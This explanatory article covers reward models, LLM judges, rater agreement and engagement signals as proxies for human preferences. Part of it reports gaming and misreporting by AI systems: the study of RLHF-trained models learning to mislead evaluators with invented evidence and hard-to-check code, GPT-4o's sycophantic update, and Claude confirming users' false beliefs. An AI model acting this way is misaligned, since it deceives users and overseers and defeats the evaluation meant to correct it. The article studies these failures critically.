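# How reliably reward models, engagement signals and automated graders stand in for human preferences

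## How a reward model is built, used and judged reliable

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose between two responses, so that responses people like better should score higher. They then train chatbots such as ChatGPT to produce responses that score well. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want from a language model. Developers also use two other kinds of proxy. Engagement signals are logged user behaviour, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting. Automated graders are programs or language models that judge outputs in place of a person.

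Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in detail. Most later systems use variations of InstructGPT's method.

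### Why a learned score is needed

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is a different task from helping the person who typed the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large untuned model supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

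Nobody has a formula for a good response that developers could train on. Most people cannot say what makes one letter of apology better than another, but they can usually pick the better of two, and RLHF builds on that ability.

Training produces far too many responses for people to judge them all. The model generates new ones at every step, and according to Lambert, a run often lasts thousands or millions of batches. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Instead, a reward model trained on a fixed set of earlier human choices scored every response.

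### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses that hired labellers had written, so that it could follow instructions passably. It then sampled several responses to each prompt from such models, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one the person chose. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

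To fit the score, engineers remove the layer of the language model that outputs words and put in one that outputs a single number. They also need an assumption that links numbers to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

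The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B. In the second case, the next update narrows the gap between the two scores.

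The training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares a score on one prompt with a score on another. A response may score well because the responses it was compared with were poor.

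The formula also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. When it predicts a 73% preference for A, the fitted score is the same whether everyone wavers or 73 people in 100 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have captured the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

The standard check on a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write it as

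accuracy = (number of pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and 100% is out of reach in practice because raters disagree with one another. Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 5, even though some training methods that use the scores treat those two leads very differently.

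### Training on the score

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" because it is in effect a rule for producing responses. Reward-weighted training is any training that makes responses more likely in proportion to their score.

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is best-of-n, which doesn't train the policy. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 16, the system must generate and score sixteen responses for every question. Rejection sampling builds the improvement into the policy by fine-tuning it to imitate the highest-scoring responses to many prompts. Both methods use only the order of the scores, so doubling the gaps between scores would not change which responses are selected.

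Weighted fine-tuning trains on all the sampled responses but weights each by its score. The usual weight is exp(score/β), where β is a positive number chosen by the developer. At β = 1, a response that scores one point above another counts 2.7 times as much in training. At β = 0.5 it counts 7.4 times as much, and at β = 0.1 about 22,000 times, which is close to training on only the highest-scoring response. Because the weights depend on the size of score differences, two reward models with identical pairwise accuracy can train quite different policies.

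In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch, so training can reach responses that the starting model would almost never have given. However, the reward model learned from comparisons among earlier models' responses, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses differ more from those.

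Developers therefore charge the policy for travelling. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, and train the policy π to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt and y the response. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the penalty holds the policy near the data used in training. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still brings a rise in true quality.

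The best possible policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), the same weights as in weighted fine-tuning. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores A one point higher than B. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives A 73% of the time, just as often as people would choose it. At β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, so the chatbot almost never gives the answer that 27% of raters prefer, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. If the one-point difference is a mistake, training magnifies it in the same way.

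Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Oprea and Bâra note that a developer who does this gives up a standalone scorer that can rank or filter other outputs and be audited separately from the policy.

### Graders, rubrics and verifiers

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and developers now leave much of the judging to automated graders. Researchers call a grader a judge when it is a language model. In the common set-up that Lambert describes, the judge receives instructions, the user's question and two responses, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. A widely copied set of instructions tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, presumably because its designers expected both to skew the verdicts.

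*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt and computes the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w × s, where s is the response's mark on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for urging the user to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and take away 4 for suggesting a dose of a prescription drug. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses negative weights like this last one for undesirable properties and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. A rubric shows where a response lost points, which a single score does not. But a response earns nothing for qualities the rubric leaves out, and a judge must still decide whether it meets each criterion, so the reward depends heavily on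 the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out.

A verifier is an automated grader that checks a response against a reference answer or a test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with verifiers, gives the typical examples of checking that the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or that code passes its tests. Such a check takes little compute and returns the same result every time, but it is mostly unavailable for open-ended helpfulness. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that judge an AI agent's finished work against criteria in ordinary language, and these systems can make mistakes.

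Only a few developers describe the mix of signals they use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written about the GPT-4o model, says the reward signals were meant to measure whether responses were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. One update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved further from the InstructGPT recipe. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses simple verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single score, with rubrics and a judge. The policy itself is the judge, and it learns to write and to grade in the same training.

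DeepSeek claims that this arrangement performs better with very few human labels, but it is describing its own product, and Lambert reports that judges of this type have tended to score below ordinary reward models on the benchmarks built to test both. The move towards rubrics does seem widespread, though. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) calls them increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, but warns that a reward from a language model carries over that model's biases. A policy that grades its own answers may well miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

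### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call one of these signals reliable may mean that it predicts people's choices, that training on it produces a policy people judge to be better, or that a company can trust it when deciding whether to release a model. Each claim needs its own test. Pairwise accuracy tests whether the signal predicts choices. Testing whether it improves a policy requires new human comparisons between the trained policy and an older one. The main evaluation of InstructGPT used such comparisons, with labellers judging responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. For a release decision, the company needs to know how often the grader passes outputs it should have stopped, on the kinds of requests the model will receive in use, and whether that rate is tolerable given the harm.

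A reward model can predict raters' choices well and still train a bad policy. Suppose raters pick the longer of two responses 70% of the time, because the starting model's longer responses usually cover more of the question. A reward model that only counts words then has a pairwise accuracy of 70%. A policy trained on it writes longer responses, at first by covering more of the question and soon by padding. The reward model has not changed, but length no longer tracks quality because the policy now adds words just to raise its score. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Real reward models are subtler than a word count, but the literature that Oprea and Bâra review also shows that high accuracy on familiar pairs does not guarantee a better policy. Experiments at OpenAI with simulated raters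 have traced how accuracy and policy quality diverge.

Evidence that people prefer a new policy to the old one does not show that it is good enough to release. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of comparisons but gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 responses. Reviewers who read 2,000 of its responses have an 82% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, yet a service that answers a million questions a day would give about a hundred dangerous answers daily. A Bradley-Terry score cannot settle whether the policy is good enough either, because the score has no fixed zero and no passing mark unless someone measures what a given score means in practice.

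OpenAI faced a version of this problem with its April 2025 update. Offline tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Liking a response in the moment is weaker evidence than a considered judgement, so it is debatable whether those users were better off by their own standards. Even if they were, the results could not have justified the release, because OpenAI's pre-release evaluations did not test for sycophancy.

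## How far human raters agree: the comparisons behind InstructGPT

When two of OpenAI's labellers compared the same pair of responses for InstructGPT, they chose the same one about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about 72% of the time. Whether 72% is a good result depends on the highest accuracy any model could have reached, which depends on why the labellers disagreed.

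### Who compared what

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to Ouyang and colleagues, most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI tested how well candidates spotted harmful outputs and handled sensitive prompts, and considered how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

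The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, some written by the labellers and the rest by customers trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, and about another quarter were open questions or requests for ideas. Labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer wanted, without knowing where the response would be used.

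OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm in the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction to reward such admissions was partly responsible for this reply.

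### Agreement, accuracy and the ceiling

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

To test how well reward models predict the choices of unfamiliar people, the researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as a second labeller would have, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. All the labellers had come through the same hiring process, so this was a mild test of whether the models generalise to new people.

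Agreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose that on every pair, each rater picks the majority's choice with probability q, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both side with the majority or both depart from it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting agreement to 0.73 gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

A perfect model of the majority view would therefore match a single rater's choice 84% of the time. By this calculation, InstructGPT's reward model fell about 12 points short of the best possible accuracy.

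The calculation assumes that raters err independently and that every pair is equally hard. If some pairs are harder than others, the ceiling is lower. In the extreme case, all raters agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two raters still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but no model can predict a rater's choice more than 73% of the time. The ceiling could therefore be between 73% and 84%, so an accuracy of 72.4% might be close to the ceiling or well below it.

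*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose method InstructGPT followed, provides some evidence on this. Researchers on that project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, so difficulty did vary. But replacing one labeller's choice with the majority choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts a rise to 78% if all pairs are equally hard, and no rise in the coin-toss case. For summaries, then, the ceiling was probably near the top of the range. Nobody can run the same check on most of InstructGPT's data, because OpenAI saved money by having only one person label most comparisons.

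The ceiling applies only to predicting what raters choose. If all raters share an error, such as favouring confident answers, they agree more often and the formula gives a higher ceiling, but their choices are no better a guide to quality.

Even so, training on these noisy labels greatly improved the policy. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and the second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

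More recent agreement figures vary mostly with the question that raters answer:

- In *TaP* (2025), human annotators who could choose either response or a tie agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs.
- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed attention checks agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The formula puts the ceiling there at 67%.
- *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations. It reports a kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, 73% agreement between two equally common options is a kappa of 0.46.
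- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a chatbot's response contained a specified violation, which is a yes-or-no question and not a preference.

A reward model's accuracy means little without the rate at which raters agree on the same data. An accuracy of 65% would be close to the limit set by rater agreement when judging persuasiveness, but poor on a task where raters agree 89% of the time.

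### Careless labels and real disagreement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where no single choice is correct. For example, one user may want a detailed answer that another finds too long. Collecting more votes helps with noise, because mistakes tend to cancel out, but it only measures the split more precisely when people want different things.

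An agreement rate of 73% is compatible with either explanation. The direct test is to show raters the same pair twice. A rater who changes sides is unsure or careless, while one who keeps choosing the minority answer probably prefers it. Discussion is a rougher test. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over. Much of their earlier disagreement may have come from oversights or different readings of the task, though people also defer to one another in discussion.

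Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random answers would mostly have cancelled out, so these annotators must have leaned in particular directions.

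In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests the preferences were weakly held, but it doesn't prove the original choices were arbitrary, because a person can have a good reason for choosing a text and then forget which one it was. Wu also found that pairwise accuracy, the standard check, barely changes when a large share of the training labels is corrupted, so it would give little warning of bad labels.

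Developers who treat all disagreement as error risk deleting the minority's views. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets, then reversing the labels that differed from its predictions, which were 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. The reversed labels then served as the ground truth. A policy trained on them improved more than one trained on the originals, so many of the original labels were probably mistakes. But if each rater sides with the majority 84% of the time, a model that predicted the majority perfectly would differ from 16% of labels even if every rater had been careful and sincere. An average improvement can't show whether the people who gave those labels ended up with a worse chatbot. In the summarisation project, cleaning the data by leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not help the reward model.

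### One score for people who want different things

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about hair loss during chemotherapy, and only answer A includes a joke. Sixty people slightly prefer A. The other 40 find the joke hurtful and strongly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by log(60/40), or 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if the 40 barely cared, because each person makes one choice however strongly they feel. If a policy started out equally likely to give either answer, training it on these scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would make it give the joke answer 98% of the time.

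If A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the 60 people and 5 points less to each of the 40, choosing A gains 60 points and loses 200. Adding up everyone's benefit favours B, as does protecting whoever would be worst off, while a majority vote favours A. A developer who fits a reward model with a single score applies one of these rules, even without ever discussing them.

The Bradley-Terry fit does not always follow the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites an earlier result that the fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that in effect ranks each option by its average success against all the others. In the chemotherapy example, adding a curt third answer, C, can reverse the order of A and B even if nobody ranks C first. Suppose the 60 people rank the answers A, B, C, and the other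 40 rank them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% to A's 60%. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A.

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. If three groups of equal size rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, although every individual is consistent. Any scorer that ranks the three must get at least one of these pairs backwards, so its accuracy is at most 56%. A model that could judge each pair separately would reach 67%. A model that gives each response a single score may therefore be unable to reach the ceiling calculated from agreement rates.

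Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found larger cycles than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Those votes compare whole models across many prompts, so they don't show how common cycles are among responses to one prompt. Dong and colleagues add that a reward model that makes finer distinctions loses less information but encounters more cycles. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest for a moderately detailed representation.

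Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority's labels when a text particularly affects that minority, or training models that can adapt to different groups. A group reward model takes the user's group as an extra input, so it could score A higher for the 60 people and B higher for the 40. A personal reward model would estimate each user's scores from that user's own choices. Either could give each patient in the chemotherapy example the answer they prefer. Both need many more labels per group or person, and for a group model the developer must also know which group a user belongs to.

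Separate scores also don't help when a response affects someone else. If a user asks for help harassing a neighbour, someone must still decide how to weigh the user's wishes against the neighbour's interests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that models adapted to different groups could affect the wider society, and that developers would have to decide whose preferences to use and how groups could opt out.

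Another reply is to change the voting rule. Dong and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can make the scores follow majority choices. In the chemotherapy example, the joke would then score highest again.

### What raters cannot see

An even vote may also mean that raters missed an important difference. Xing distinguishes pairs whose responses are close in quality from pairs whose difference in quality is hard to see, such as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. The Bradley-Terry model gives both kinds a small score gap. In Xing's mathematical model, the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows as 1/(*a*²*d*²), where *d* is the true difference in quality and *a* is how strongly that difference registers with raters, so halving *a* quadruples the number of labels needed.

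A policy trained on human approval might learn to make errors that people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

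The researchers trained small models by reinforcement learning on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. For 250 questions per task, evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them.

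| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the outputs barely more correct, if at all. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same questions. Evaluators worked about as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

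After training, the model was better at defending wrong answers. It had sometimes argued for one answer and ended up supporting the other, but now its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. As a check, the researchers also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

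Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy saw only the beginning, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. A policy trained this way can learn little beyond making its answers sound right.

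Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause. They found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

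Wen's team replied that limited information is realistic, since human evaluators don't have time to check everything either. That fairly describes hurried raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

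The results about the evaluators are more reliable. Experienced readers who had three minutes and the full passage approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a policy that had learned to sound convincing. Hiring more of them would not have helped, because if each evaluator independently approves 65% of wrong answers, a majority vote of three approves 72%.

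## Clicks and ratings compared with what users say they want

Most people who use a product never tell its maker what they think, but they leave a record of what they clicked, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Companies can collect this record from millions of people at little cost, and it comes from the product's own users, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what a customer wanted. A company that treats the record as a measure of satisfaction must assume that people do what they want to do. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those people report when asked "stated preferences".

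Social media is a good place to test this assumption because companies rank posts by predicted engagement and researchers can ask users about each post.

### Twitter's ranked and chronological timelines

In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological timeline, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed.

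In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the ranked and chronological timelines of 806 Twitter users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

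A person who follows angry accounts will find angry tweets in both timelines, so a difference between the timelines comes from the ranking and not from the choice of whom to follow. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological scores:

| Participants' judgement | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
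| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of +0.06 SD moves the average to about the 52nd percentile of the chronological scores, −0.18 SD to the 43rd, and +0.75 SD to the 77th. The ranking therefore greatly changed how angry the political tweets were but barely changed how much people wanted what they saw.

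Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. When asked, users rated its tweets slightly higher overall but its political tweets lower. A company that looked only at time spent would therefore have overestimated how much users preferred the ranked timeline, and wrongly concluded that they preferred its political tweets.

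The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so tweets 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets attacking the reader's own side, while tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. People who choose their own posts may therefore see fewer views they disagree with, which matters if the aim is to inform the public as well as satisfy users.

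When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the timeline contained far less of it and did not show readers more tweets from their own side. However, they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of those. A platform could search a much larger pool, perhaps including civil posts from political opponents.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also judged every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The study covered each timeline at only one moment. Other researchers altered the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about the opposing party, so the change in feeling after reading a tweet may not last. Even if it doesn't, the main comparison is unaffected,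 because it only requires that people's answers reflect what they want to see.

### A model of impulsive and considered choices

People can spend more time on something they do not especially want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

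Kleinberg and his co-authors model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The considered one thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all and whether to leave when impulse is not in control. They treat the considered preferences as the user's real ones.

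The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

A visit has two phases. The user first views 1/(1 − q) items on average while still interested, and gains v − W from each. After that, impulse keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which has no value and costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

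session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the considered self stays away and both numbers are zero.

Suppose v = 1.5 and W = 1, and a platform starts with content that has q = 0.9 and never triggers the impulse. It can then change the content in different ways:

| Content | Average session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
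| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 items | 7 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.85) | none | 0 |

A company that measures only session length would see the same 40% rise in engagement in both middle rows, but one change made the user better off and the other removed most of the benefit. If the company keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions lengthen to 15 items, and the visit is then worth nothing to the user. One more step makes the user quit, though the company would see steady improvement in its data until then.

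Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p increases, the benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when sessions average 11 items. Further increases in p lengthen sessions to almost 19 items while the benefit falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good signal only up to the peak, and session length does not show where the peak is.

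The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it mistakes longer sessions for happier ones, so removing the profit motive would not correct the error. The model shows that this can happen but does not measure how often it does. It also assumes that the considered self correctly estimates the benefit of a visit, which is harder to defend when the product gives advice.

### Approval of conversations with Claude

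Chatbot developers have also trained on users' reactions. OpenAI did so for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and Meta trained a series of chatbot versions for engagement. In one respect, a thumbs-up is a better signal than time spent, because the user is deliberately judging the response. But users give it soon after reading the response, often before acting on it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that might leave users worse off by their own standards. The team came from the University of Toronto, the ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

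A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what they did next. The researchers therefore rated the potential for each kind of harm:

- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude might confirm a user's theory that the government is following them.
- **Distorted value judgements.** Claude might declare a user's partner toxic when the user has not worked out what they find acceptable.
- **Distorted actions.** Claude might write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

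A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. The researchers call cases with such signs "actualized".

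On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient for a four-level scale, since a mild case rated moderate would count as a success. The first stage also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rates are best read as rough estimates, as the researchers advise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

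Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held for all three kinds of harm and was similar across subject areas.

The transcripts suggest this is because users usually got what they asked for and had no reason yet to think it was bad for them. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and most of these users were asking for agreement. Users who wanted a moral verdict or a ready-made message usually got one too. The researchers also leave open the possibility that some users like handing over decisions.

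The pattern reversed for two kinds of actualized harm. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to approve of it. Even so, the timing is informative, because approval was high while the harm was only possible and low once the user had recognised it.

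This reversal did not occur when users' beliefs had actually been distorted. Approval stayed above average in those cases, presumably because people who believe something false do not know that it is false. In the larger sample, most such users kept their false beliefs, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with regretted actions but might do little for false beliefs.

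### Who gives ratings

The 500,000 rated conversations came from people who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues warn that conversations that went wrong may be overrepresented. Differences in who leaves a rating can mislead a developer. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with Claude's relationship advice, but only 2% of the satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied ones. Out of 1,000 users, 18 click thumbs-up and 10 click thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 64%. If 80% are satisfied with its cooking advice and 4% of both groups leave a rating, the approval rate there is 80%. The developer would wrongly conclude that users prefer the cooking advice, and collecting more ratings in the same way would only increase its confidence in that conclusion.

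The mix of raters can also change over time. In the feedback data, potential for harm became more common during 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Complaints about basic errors also become rarer as models make fewer of them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

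Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different response. Users who confide in Claude may already like it more. The higher approval is therefore evidence that harmful conversations don't get lower ratings, but weaker evidence that users prefer such conversations to a good alternative.

### A reward model on the same kind of prompt

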